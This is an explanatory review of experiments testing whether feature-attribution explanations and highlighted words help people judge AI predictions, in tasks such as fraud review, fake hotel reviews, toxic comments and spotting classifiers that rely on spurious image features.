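The analysts first reviewed 200 payments with no information from the model, then another 200 with its score. Finally, they reviewed 300 payments with each of three attribution methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees). The display listed the six features with the largest scores, in red if they made fraud more likely and in green if they made it less likely. Half of the payments were fraudulent.

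| What the analysts saw | Right decisions | Frauds caught | Genuine payments blocked | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

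The score made the analysts faster but less accurate, barely above chance. Adding explanations raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points, though it stayed below what they had achieved with the payment details alone. None of the three gains over the score-only condition was statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain as significant, but the tests in the original paper don't support this. Even the drop in accuracy with the score was significant only at a lenient threshold of 0.10 (p = 0.08).

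Jesus and colleagues suggest that the score harmed accuracy because the model was uncertain about all these payments. Every score lay near the middle of the scale, so the scores revealed little about which payments were fraudulent, but they may have encouraged the analysts to look less closely at the details. An attribution has a similar weakness here because it explains why the model gave a middling score, while the analyst needs a fact that would settle the case.

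The three methods also gave the analysts rather different reasons. For the same payment, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared on average fewer than a quarter of their six features. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one of them appeared in 90 per cent of its explanations. The analysts rated LIME as less helpful for deciding quickly than the other two, perhaps because its explanations varied so little.

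### What changed in a more realistic test

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the fraud experiment with the same analysts, retailer and attribution methods, but with new payments and a design closer to the analysts' real work. They found no evidence that any of the explanations improved decisions.

One change was the share of fraud. Among the payments that analysts really review, about 15 per cent are fraudulent, not half. The earlier results show how much this can matter. If the analysts had caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of genuine payments, but only 15 per cent of payments had been fraudulent, their accuracy would have been roughly as follows:

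| What the analysts saw | Accuracy with 50% fraud | Accuracy with 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62% | 77% |
| Details and score | 51% | 72% |
| Details, score and LIME | 59% | 80% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 78% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 60% | 79% |

Payment details alone gave the best result when 50 per cent of payments were fraudulent, but all three explanations do better at 15 per cent, because analysts blocked fewer genuine payments when they had explanations. The result at 15 per cent is only a calculation, and people may behave differently when fraud is rarer. Accuracy is also a flawed measure here, because an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85 per cent of the time, more often than analysts in any of the conditions.

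Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the money that mistakes would cost the retailer. A blocked genuine payment may lose the sale and perhaps the customer. An approved fraud loses the goods, incurs a charge from the card company and may attract more fraudsters. Their measure, percent dollar regret, can be written as

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{(\beta + \delta\lambda)\,B + \alpha\,A}{(1+\lambda)\,L}$$

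Here $B$ is the total value of genuine payments the analyst blocked, $A$ is the value of frauds the analyst approved, and $L$ is the value of all genuine payments. A blocked customer abandons the purchase with probability $\beta$ and never returns with probability $\delta$. A customer's expected future business is worth $\lambda$ times the current payment, and an approved fraud costs the retailer $\alpha$ times its value.

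Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, $\delta$ is 0.1, $\lambda$ is 3 and $\alpha$ is 3, and the genuine payments total $10,000. One analyst makes one mistake, blocking a genuine payment of $1,000. This costs the retailer $800, or 2 per cent of the $40,000 it could have earned in the long run. Another analyst makes four mistakes, approving frauds of $20 each, which cost $240 in total, or 0.6 per cent. The second analyst is less accurate but costs the retailer much less. An attribution that mostly helped with small payments could therefore raise accuracy but hardly affect the retailer's income.

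The analysts could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. In the earlier experiment, an analyst who was unsure had to guess, and an explanation might have influenced that guess. Now the analyst can send those payments to the senior colleague, who is more likely to decide correctly, but the extra review takes time and costs money.

Amarasinghe and colleagues increased the number of payments to 500 in every condition and added two control groups, which saw random or irrelevant explanations. These explanations serve the same purpose as placebo heatmaps.

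The new experiment changed all of these things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. The larger sample alone might explain the different conclusion, because the earlier gains were well within the range of chance. Both experiments also used the same few analysts. Including more payments gives a better estimate of how these analysts work, but does not show whether analysts elsewhere would respond the same way.

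### Eight Shapley variants

The 2026 experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether calculating SHAP scores differently might make them more helpful. It used the eight Shapley variants mentioned earlier, which differ in what they substitute for a missing feature. The 37 participants made 3,735 reviews. The paper calls them all analysts, but only five were professional fraud analysts. Two-thirds of the participants already knew about Shapley values.

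The cases came from five datasets: one of real card payments, one on health risks in pregnancy, two on different kinds of credit, and one on income. For each dataset, the researchers trained two models, a simple weighted sum and one built from decision trees. Only 10 to 38 per cent of the participants who answered, depending on the dataset, said they had relevant knowledge.

Each variant normally needs its own software, whose approximations could affect the scores. To avoid this, the researchers trained neural networks of the same design to produce the scores for every variant. Participants saw the model's risk score and the details of the case, usually with a chart from one variant and sometimes without one. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The layout was always the same,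 and participants did not know which variant they were seeing.

The researchers reported the results as odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio above 1 means participants were right more often, or more confident, than without a chart. The ratios for clarity compare each chart with the average chart.

| Variant | Right decision | Higher confidence | Clear explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
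| Baseline of average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform (random values within a range) | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal (each missing value drawn separately) | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional (values from cases with certain scores) | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No variant produced a statistically significant change in accuracy. If people were right 70 per cent of the time without a chart, the ratios would correspond to accuracies of between 64 and 74 per cent with one. But the estimates are rough. For the joint-marginal variant, which had the best result, the margin of error includes both a loss of about 5 percentage points and a gain of about 10. The study is therefore good evidence that no variant brings a large improvement, though a smaller but still useful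 one remains possible.

Three variants (the conditional, the counterfactual and the baseline of average values) raised the odds of higher confidence by about half but did not measurably improve participants' decisions. For example, if people were strongly confident in 40 per cent of their decisions without a chart, this increase would raise that share to 50 per cent.

The rise in confidence was not obviously due to clearer explanations. Participants found the joint-marginal charts clearest, but those charts did not significantly raise confidence. The conditional variant raised confidence most, although its charts were not significantly clearer than average. Charts with a baseline of zero were the most confusing and lengthened a typical decision by about 16 per cent. No variant sped up the slowest decisions.

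The quality of the model's score mattered far more than the choice of chart. When the score was far from the truth, participants were much less likely to decide correctly, as one would expect if they were following it. Professional analysts spent about 12 per cent less time on a typical case than the other participants, but were no more accurate. Only five analysts took part, and four datasets were outside their field, so these results are weak evidence of how well analysts judge fraud.

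Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see the rise in confidence as a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. The finding is worrying because a confident analyst may be less likely to escalate a case or look at it again. But greater confidence does not necessarily mean greater reliance on the model. The published results do not show whether the charts led people to accept more of the model's errors, because they combine right and wrong predictions in a single measure of accuracy.

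Five of the paper's seven authors list Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, as an affiliation, and Feedzai employees also took part in both of the earlier fraud experiments, so the evidence on professional fraud review comes largely from one group of researchers. Feedzai would presumably have preferred to find that explanations help its customers, so the negative results go against its commercial interests. The authors have published the 2026 study's 3,735 reviews, which other researchers can reanalyse, but the payment data remain private.

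## Highlighted words in decisions about texts

Highlighted words have helped people read faster and work out what an AI had predicted, but in most experiments they have not helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Texts seem well suited to attributions because people can read the highlighted words in context, but highlighting also makes it tempting to skip the surrounding sentences.

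### Shaded words and rationales

Software can shade words by their attribution scores, or it can mark a rationale, a short extract from the input that is sufficient for the model to make its prediction. Every word in a rationale is marked in the same shade.

Some models produce a rationale as part of their calculation. One neural network selects words from the text as the rationale, and another makes the prediction from those words alone. Training rewards the pair for predicting accurately and for selecting few words. Readers can therefore be sure that the second network used no words outside the rationale. But the first network processes the whole text, and the rationale does not show why it selected those words.

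A highlighted extract may be enough for a model's prediction but leave out much of the evidence for it. If a comment begins with an insult and ends with a threat, the insult alone may be enough for a model to label it toxic, and the threat stays unmarked. In *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018), Carton, Mei and Resnick argue that such a minimal rationale shows a moderator only part of what is wrong with a comment. They therefore added a network that tries to make the prediction from the unmarked words. Whenever it succeeds, training pushes the network that selects the words to mark more of the text.

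### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by people who had only imagined their stay. Each condition had 80 workers, who judged 20 reviews each. The study's classifier added up a fixed weight for each word in a review, and it classified 87 per cent of the reviews correctly. The display shaded the ten words with the largest weights in blue. Lai and Tan used a single colour because separate colours for "genuine" and "fake" would have revealed the prediction.

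| What participants saw besides the review | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and shaded words | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

People who saw shaded words without the label did only slightly better than people who had no help. Even that gain may have come from the three practice reviews. One of these was a fake with "my" highlighted many times, and a participant reported simply looking for the same pattern.

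Adding shaded words to the label raised accuracy by more than ten points, but greater trust alone could explain the gain, because accepting every label would have scored 87 per cent. Participants who saw shaded words accepted 78.7 per cent of the labels. That rate and their accuracy imply that they accepted about 79 per cent of the right labels and 74 per cent of the wrong ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

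Other results suggest that the highlights worked mainly by persuasion. When the software shaded words at random, participants still accepted 73.4 per cent of the labels, significantly more than when they saw the label alone. The statement about accuracy, which explained nothing about the review, helped at least as much as the shaded words. Participants even trusted the classifier more when the researchers falsely described it as 50 per cent accurate than when they gave no figure. That effect disappeared when the researchers added that 50 per cent meant correct 5 times out of 10.

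### Training people to read the highlights

Readers often can't see why a particular word suggests that a review is fake. The classifier treated "Chicago" as a sign of a fake, probably because people who invent a stay name the city, while real guests mention particular places. Highlighting the word doesn't explain this. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tested whether training would help, in three experiments with 480 crowd workers each.

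In the first experiment, participants had no help while they judged the reviews. Beforehand, some had read guidelines, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives and fewer details about the layout of the hotel. Others had studied ten highlighted reviews with the answers, or both the reviews and the guidelines. Trained participants were right about 60 per cent of the time. Participants did better with each of the five versions of the training than with none, but the difference was significant for only two versions.

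A smaller study, in which 16 engineering students thought aloud, suggests why the training achieved so little. Of the 12 who studied highlighted examples, seven relied on memorised words or patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." All 12 were confused about why the software had highlighted those words.

In the second experiment, all participants had the training and most also had help with each review. Highlighting words in one colour did not significantly improve accuracy, but using two colours, red for words typical of fake reviews and green for words typical of genuine ones, raised it to about 70 per cent. Adding the predicted label, the guidelines and a statement of the classifier's accuracy brought no significant further gain.

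The two colours probably helped because they revealed the classifier's prediction. The classifier adds up the weights of the words, so it usually labels a mostly red review as fake. This would explain why adding the label made so little difference. No group saw the label without highlights, so it is unclear whether participants had learned to recognise fakes or were following the classifier. With two-colour highlights, 26 of 320 participants did better than the classifier on their own 20 reviews, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. This is encouraging, but some of the 26 may have been lucky, since each participant judged only 20 reviews.

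The third experiment compared highlights from the simple classifier with highlights from BERT, a neural language model. People did better with the simple classifier's highlights, although BERT was more accurate (90.9 per cent against 86.3). The simple classifier gives a word the same weight in every review, so what people learn from one review applies to the next, whereas BERT's score for a word can change with the context. Training helped with both models, but even trained participants with the better highlights were right only about 70 per cent of the time.

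### Toxic comments

Following the classifier was always a good strategy with the hotel reviews. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, avoided this problem by choosing many comments that their classifier got wrong. Because toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, 108 people first rated the comments, which came from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Another 480 then predicted what share of the raters had found each comment toxic, choosing among four ranges, such as 50 to 75 per cent. The classifier picked the right range for only 37.5 per cent of the comments.

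The researchers tested three kinds of highlighting. Full highlights marked everything the classifier labeled toxic. Short rationales marked only the passage that best supported the prediction. Keyword highlights came from a simpler model and marked typically toxic words regardless of context.

| What participants saw besides the comment | Right range | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments judged toxic | Seconds per comment |
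|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Full highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and short rationale | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.7 |
| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

Seeing the prediction made participants agree with the classifier more often, whether it was right or wrong. Adding full highlights changed neither their agreement nor their accuracy. The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so it could have missed a smaller one.

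The three kinds of highlighting did not differ significantly either. This was a weak test of whether a rationale should be short or complete, because the classifier labeled about half the comments harmless and marked little or nothing in them, so all three displays of those comments looked much the same.

Participants who saw full highlights without a prediction missed significantly more toxic comments but wrongly labeled significantly fewer harmless ones as toxic. Carton and colleagues suggest that people focused on the highlighted words and neglected the rest, which sometimes contained the toxic part. When participants saw both the prediction and highlights, they became more willing to reject a "toxic" label, because the highlighted phrase gave them something to dispute, but less willing to question a "harmless" one, because a comment without highlights looked safe.

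Whether this change would benefit a website depends on how common toxic comments are. In the full Wikipedia collection, about one comment in ten is toxic. If the error rates stayed the same, people reading 1,000 comments from that collection with highlights would miss about 8 more toxic ones but wrongly label about 41 fewer harmless ones as toxic. The clearest benefit of highlighting was speed. Participants took longer when they had to weigh the classifier's prediction against their own opinion, and full highlights removed that delay.

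The highlights for a false alarm can look as convincing as those for a correct detection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined SHAP scores for a toxic-comment classifier. When the classifier wrongly flagged a comment, SHAP sometimes highlighted a single swear word or political term that was not toxic in its context. A moderator would have to read the whole sentence to notice the mistake, and might not do so after seeing a highlighted swear word.

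### Beer, books and exam questions

Bansal and colleagues tested highlights on beer and book reviews with an AI that was right 84 per cent of the time, about as often as their participants. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its confidence score. People judged 82 per cent of the beer reviews correctly on their own, 89 per cent with the prediction and confidence score, and 88 per cent when words supporting the predicted label were also highlighted. The teams therefore achieved complementary performance, but the highlights did not contribute to it.

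On beer reviews, highlighting the words behind the predicted label made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Averaging over both cases hides these opposite effects. The same happened with questions from a law school admission test, although the explanations there were short written arguments.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, highlights improved accuracy by 5 per cent. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could judge those reviews correctly without help. After seeing the AI make obvious mistakes, participants may have stopped trusting it, however persuasive the highlights were. In a sample of participants' comments, 30 per cent of those who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23 per cent for beer reviews and 11 per cent for the exam questions.

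The researchers tried to reduce overreliance by highlighting evidence for both labels whenever the AI's confidence was below about 89 per cent. People agreed with these predictions less often as a result, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. In each set of 50 reviews, highlights for both labels appeared on seven of the AI's eight errors but also on 18 correct predictions, so people who became warier of all these reviews risked rejecting more good advice than bad.

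One of the researchers also selected highlights by hand, choosing a short, convincing phrase for each label. Among people who judged beer reviews, 53 per cent found these phrases useful, compared with 38 per cent for the AI's highlights, but their decisions were no more accurate. LIME's poor word choices are therefore unlikely to be the main reason that highlights failed to help.

Another reason may be that some participants used the highlights to skim. Of those who mentioned using the highlights, 27 per cent for beer reviews and 32 per cent for book reviews said they used them to read faster. Only 17 per cent said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. Someone who skims a review for highlighted praise can easily miss a complaint that the AI also overlooked.

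### Quiz players

Highlights worked better in Quizbowl, a quiz that rewards speed. Each question appears one word at a time, with the hardest clues first, and players can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. A right answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, gave players a computer teammate that searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for the closest match.

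The computer could show three kinds of help: a list of guesses with scores, passages from the texts it had found, and highlights on the words in the question that matched those passages. The software turned each kind on or off at random. The analysis covered 30 quiz enthusiasts, who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 crowd workers, who answered 600. It accounted for each player's ability and each question's difficulty.

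Highlights were the most useful single aid for the enthusiasts, and combining them with the passages helped even more. The crowd workers benefited most from the passages, and adding highlights did not help them further. An expert who sees which clue the computer has matched may know at once whether its guess fits. A novice may need to read the passage, and has little time to do so while the question is still appearing.

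One question described an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax because of the Mexican-American War. The software found a passage about Henry David Thoreau and highlighted "refused", "poll tax" and "Mexican-American War" in it. Three enthusiasts who saw the passage correctly answered "Civil Disobedience" before half the question had appeared. No enthusiast without the passage answered correctly until 72 per cent of the question was visible.

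The help also made players interrupt sooner, and highlights had the largest effect. Without help, novices waited much longer than experts. With it, they answered about as early as experts but were less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much, while experts were better at ignoring its bad suggestions.

Knowledge may not be the only reason for the difference. The enthusiasts competed against one another and could win prizes, and seven of them answered all 160 questions. The crowd workers played alone and usually stopped after the required 20, so they had less practice with the display. Similar systems had also beaten top quiz players, so trusting the computer was often a good strategy.

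### Which words appear, and who bears the errors

Which words are highlighted can also affect how fairly people treat different groups. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each one described a professor or a teacher. All participants saw an AI's prediction, and two of the three experimental groups also saw words highlighted with LIME.

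The highlights came from two classifiers. One used only words related to the jobs, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used only words that predict a person's gender, such as "she" and "husband". The researchers chose 14 biographies for which both classifiers made the same prediction, so the two groups saw different highlights but the same advice. The advice was right for eight biographies. The six errors all followed gender stereotypes, as the classifiers labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

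Participants were right 59.5 per cent of the time with the prediction alone, 56.9 per cent with job-related words highlighted and 58.0 per cent with gendered words highlighted. These differences were not significant, but the highlights changed which predictions people rejected. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that participants rejected 4.5 percentage points more of the AI's predictions with gendered words highlighted than with job-related ones. With gendered words highlighted, they were more likely to call a woman a professor when the AI had called her a teacher, regardless of which she was. With job-related words highlighted, they corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about men.

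Participants who saw only the prediction mistook 41.3 per cent of the female professors for teachers, compared with 21.9 per cent of the male ones. Highlighting gendered words halved this gap to 9.7 percentage points, while highlighting job-related words widened it.

Gendered highlights thus reduced unfairness without helping participants recognise mistakes. The choice of biographies made this possible. The AI labelled six women as teachers, and three of them really were, so a participant who rejected all six labels would have been as accurate as one who accepted them all. If most such labels had been right, rejecting them more often would have made people less accurate.

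The highlighted words also affected how fair participants thought the AI was. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its fairness 3.53 when it highlighted job-related words and 2.54 when it highlighted gendered ones, although its predictions contained the same stereotyped errors in both cases. Participants who gave the lowest ratings rejected 52 per cent of its predictions, compared with 31 per cent for those who gave the highest. Those who gave low ratings rejected more of both the correct and the incorrect predictions. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a company could make a biased system seem fair by having it highlight harmless-looking words.

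### Marked facts in language models' answers

Most of these experiments used classifiers that choose between a few labels. Language models now write whole answers, which raises the question of how to test explanations in that setting. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP (2024)* is about testing explanations in natural language processing, the field of software that handles human language.

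A language model can also mark its own input. *HoT* (2025) introduced Highlighted Chain of Thought, which prompts the model to repeat the question with tags around the key phrases. The model then writes an answer that refers back to the tagged phrases, so a reader can trace a statement in the answer to the fact it is based on.

These tags resemble a rationale, but the model writes them as part of its text. No separate calculation measures how much each phrase affected the answer, so the model may tag a fact it did not use or leave out one it did. The tags can still help a reader check the answer against the question. If the question gives a train's departure time as 9.40 and the answer refers to that phrase but uses 9.14, a reader who compares the two will find the mistake. But if the answer copies the departure time and journey time correctly and adds them wrongly, every highlighted fact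 will match even though the arrival time is wrong.

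## Using attributions to find a model that relies on the wrong features

Heatmaps have been better at helping people decide whether to trust a model overall than at helping them judge single predictions. For example, they can show a developer that a classifier relies on the background instead of the object. In experiments, heatmaps have worked best for this when the flaw was easy to see and appeared in most pictures. Even then, people who noticed something odd did not always reject the model.

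### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made their husky and wolf classifier bad by training it on only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing LIME explanations of the same ten predictions.

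| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. Being asked the same questions again may also have made them suspicious. The experiment didn't include a good classifier, so it can't show whether LIME would have made the students distrust one.

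### The same test on three classifiers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a better-controlled version with a similar husky and wolf classifier in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, the study of 1,150 crowd workers mentioned earlier. In this forward simulation task, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without heatmaps. They did this three times, with new examples each time.

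Colin and colleagues used three classifiers and analysed the results of about 240 people for each. One group saw no heatmaps with the examples, and another saw placebo heatmaps that highlighted whatever stood out most to the eye. Six more groups each saw real heatmaps made by a different method. Nobody took part in more than one group.

The first classifier used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. The third, a ResNet-50 network, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The classifiers had misclassified half of the husky, wolf and fox photographs, so participants could not do well just by naming the animal. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three tests.

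| Heatmaps with the examples | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Placebo | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient map | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |

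Grad-CAM raised accuracy on huskies and wolves by 21 points, one of the largest benefits of heatmaps in any experiment. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. Since the placebo did not help, the benefit cannot have come from looking at the photographs for longer. On leaves, the significant gains came from gradient maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Grad-CAM's heatmaps may be detailed enough to show that a classifier uses the snow but too coarse to pick out the veins and edges of a leaf.

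No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues found that neither the faithfulness nor the complexity of the heatmaps could explain this. They attribute it to the limitation described earlier, that a heatmap shows where in an image the classifier's evidence is but not what that evidence is.

To test this idea, they used software to measure how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar the regions were, the less the heatmaps helped. There were only three pairs of classes, so the correlation could reflect some other difference between the tasks, but it fits Shen and Huang's finding that heatmaps did the most harm when the classes looked alike.

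A heatmap might therefore show that a skin cancer classifier responds to a ruler beside the mole, but not that it gets the mole's colour wrong. The gains in the husky and leaf experiments also fit Müller's finding that heatmaps help more often with questions about the AI than with questions about the image.

### From noticing a flaw to rejecting the model

People who can predict a classifier's mistakes may still be willing to use it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated whether each classifier was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

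One classifier was sound. Another had learned from photographs in which each breed had its own background, so that beagles always appeared in a canyon and pugs on a highway. The average ratings depended on the kind of heatmap:

| Heatmap | Sound classifier | Classifier trained on matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

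Participants rated the faulty classifier much lower than the sound one when shown gradient maps or SmoothGrad, but slightly higher when shown integrated gradients. Most said the faulty classifier's heatmaps did not highlight the part they expected, yet some recommended it anyway. The test photographs had the same matching backgrounds, so the faulty classifier presumably predicted the right breeds, and some participants may have given this more weight than an odd heatmap.

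Participants firmly rejected classifiers with other faults. One was trained on random labels, another was missing the trained weights of its last layer, and a third was tested on breeds that were not in its training data. But participants rejected them because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely mentioned the heatmaps.

Tests without participants suggest that the heatmaps would have been little help with these faults. When Adebayo and colleagues mislabeled a tenth of a network's training pictures, the heatmaps for those pictures hardly changed. Several methods produced almost the same heatmap before and after the researchers reset a network's upper layers. Heatmaps for pictures of clothes could look similar whether or not the network had learned from such pictures.

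Everyone in the 2020 experiment saw heatmaps, so it could not show how people would have judged the classifiers without them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers added a group that saw only the model's predictions. They also warned some participants that the dog classifier might rely on an irrelevant signal.

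Two groups saw other kinds of explanation. One saw concept scores, which measure how much a feature the user names, such as stripes, affects the prediction of a class. The other saw training-image rankings, which list the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table shows the median recommendation on the same 1-to-5 scale.

| What participants saw | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
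|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heatmaps lowered the median rating for the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The effect was statistically significant only without the warning, which is odd because a warning should have made the heatmaps easier to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps were ineffective. That is a little harsh, because people without a warning rated the sound classifier higher than the faulty one when they saw heatmaps, but not when they saw predictions alone. Still, a buyer who remains undecided about a classifier that relies on an irrelevant pattern has not really found the fault. The clinicians described earlier, who used biased medical models, also largely failed to act on heatmaps that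 highlighted irrelevant parts of an X-ray.

### Why the user must already suspect the flaw

Adebayo and colleagues give the example of an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. Unknown to her, it relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its images. Each heatmap explains one prediction about one image, so she can see the problem only if she inspects an X-ray with the tag and asks for the heatmap for the class that the network associates with it. If 2 per cent of the X-rays have the tag and she inspects 20 at random, there is a 67 per cent chance that none of them has it. This problem did not arise in the husky experiment because snow appeared in many of the photographs.

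*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a red patch added to the training pictures. The network mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM could not show why, because the patch was not in that picture. A different method found the training pictures that most influenced the prediction and highlighted the patch in them.

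If the engineer did suspect the tag, she could test it without a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues checked that their own models were faulty by adding the tag to pictures that a model had assigned to other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the tag. They called a model faulty if the prediction switched more than 85 per cent of the time and sound if it switched less than 10 per cent. This test measures the tag's effect directly, so engineers most need a heatmap when they don't yet know what to test.

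A heatmap can also suggest a flaw that the model does not have. Adebayo and colleagues compared SmoothGrad heatmaps of tagged pictures with an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. On their scale, identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Pictures with a tag | Similarity for a model that relies on the tag | Similarity for a sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
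| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dogs | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The sound model's heatmaps marked the tag almost as clearly as the faulty model's, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on it. Heatmaps also did badly when the faulty model relied on a blurred background, with similarities between 0.18 and 0.30. Real flaws can be just as hard to see. For example, one hip fracture classifier relied on the type of scanner, which doesn't necessarily leave a mark in any one part of the image.

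*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may reveal flaws that nobody suspected, and proposes a way to measure how well each kind of explanation reveals them. But even if a faulty model's heatmaps differ measurably from a sound model's, a user with only one model may not be able to see the difference.

### Pictures and captions

Suspecting the right flaw is not always enough either. In an experiment from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), participants knew exactly what to look for. The researchers trained image networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom. For one network, the caption always matched the picture. For another, it was random. The researchers then tested each network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it must have relied on the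 picture.

Fifty crowd workers saw four pictures at a time with heatmaps, made by either integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings identified the more important one 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one kind of heatmap led people to the right answer, the other did not.

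To classify cabs, both networks relied mainly on the picture. But people thought the network trained with matching captions relied more on the caption, and they saw no difference between the importance of picture and caption for the network trained with random captions. The heatmaps may have highlighted the captions regardless of their importance, as Adebayo and colleagues later found heatmaps did with tags. The experiment appeared in a paper that introduced concept scores as an alternative to heatmaps, so the researchers had a reason to look for cases where heatmaps fail. They also tested only two networks and three classes.

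### Choosing which cases to inspect

People are more likely to find an unexpected flaw if software helps them choose which cases to look at. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to do this for texts. They first run LIME on many messages, and write $W_{ij}$ for the size of word $j$'s score in message $i$. Their method then looks for a small set of messages $V$ with the greatest coverage:

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{some } i \in V \text{ has } W_{ij} > 0\bigr]\, I_j, \qquad I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

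The weight $I_j$ is large for words that influence many predictions, and each word adds its weight to the total only once, however many of the chosen messages contain it. The software repeatedly adds the message that raises the total most, until it reaches the number the user is willing to read. A word such as "Posting", which influenced many predictions about religion, is therefore likely to appear in the chosen messages even if nobody suspects it.

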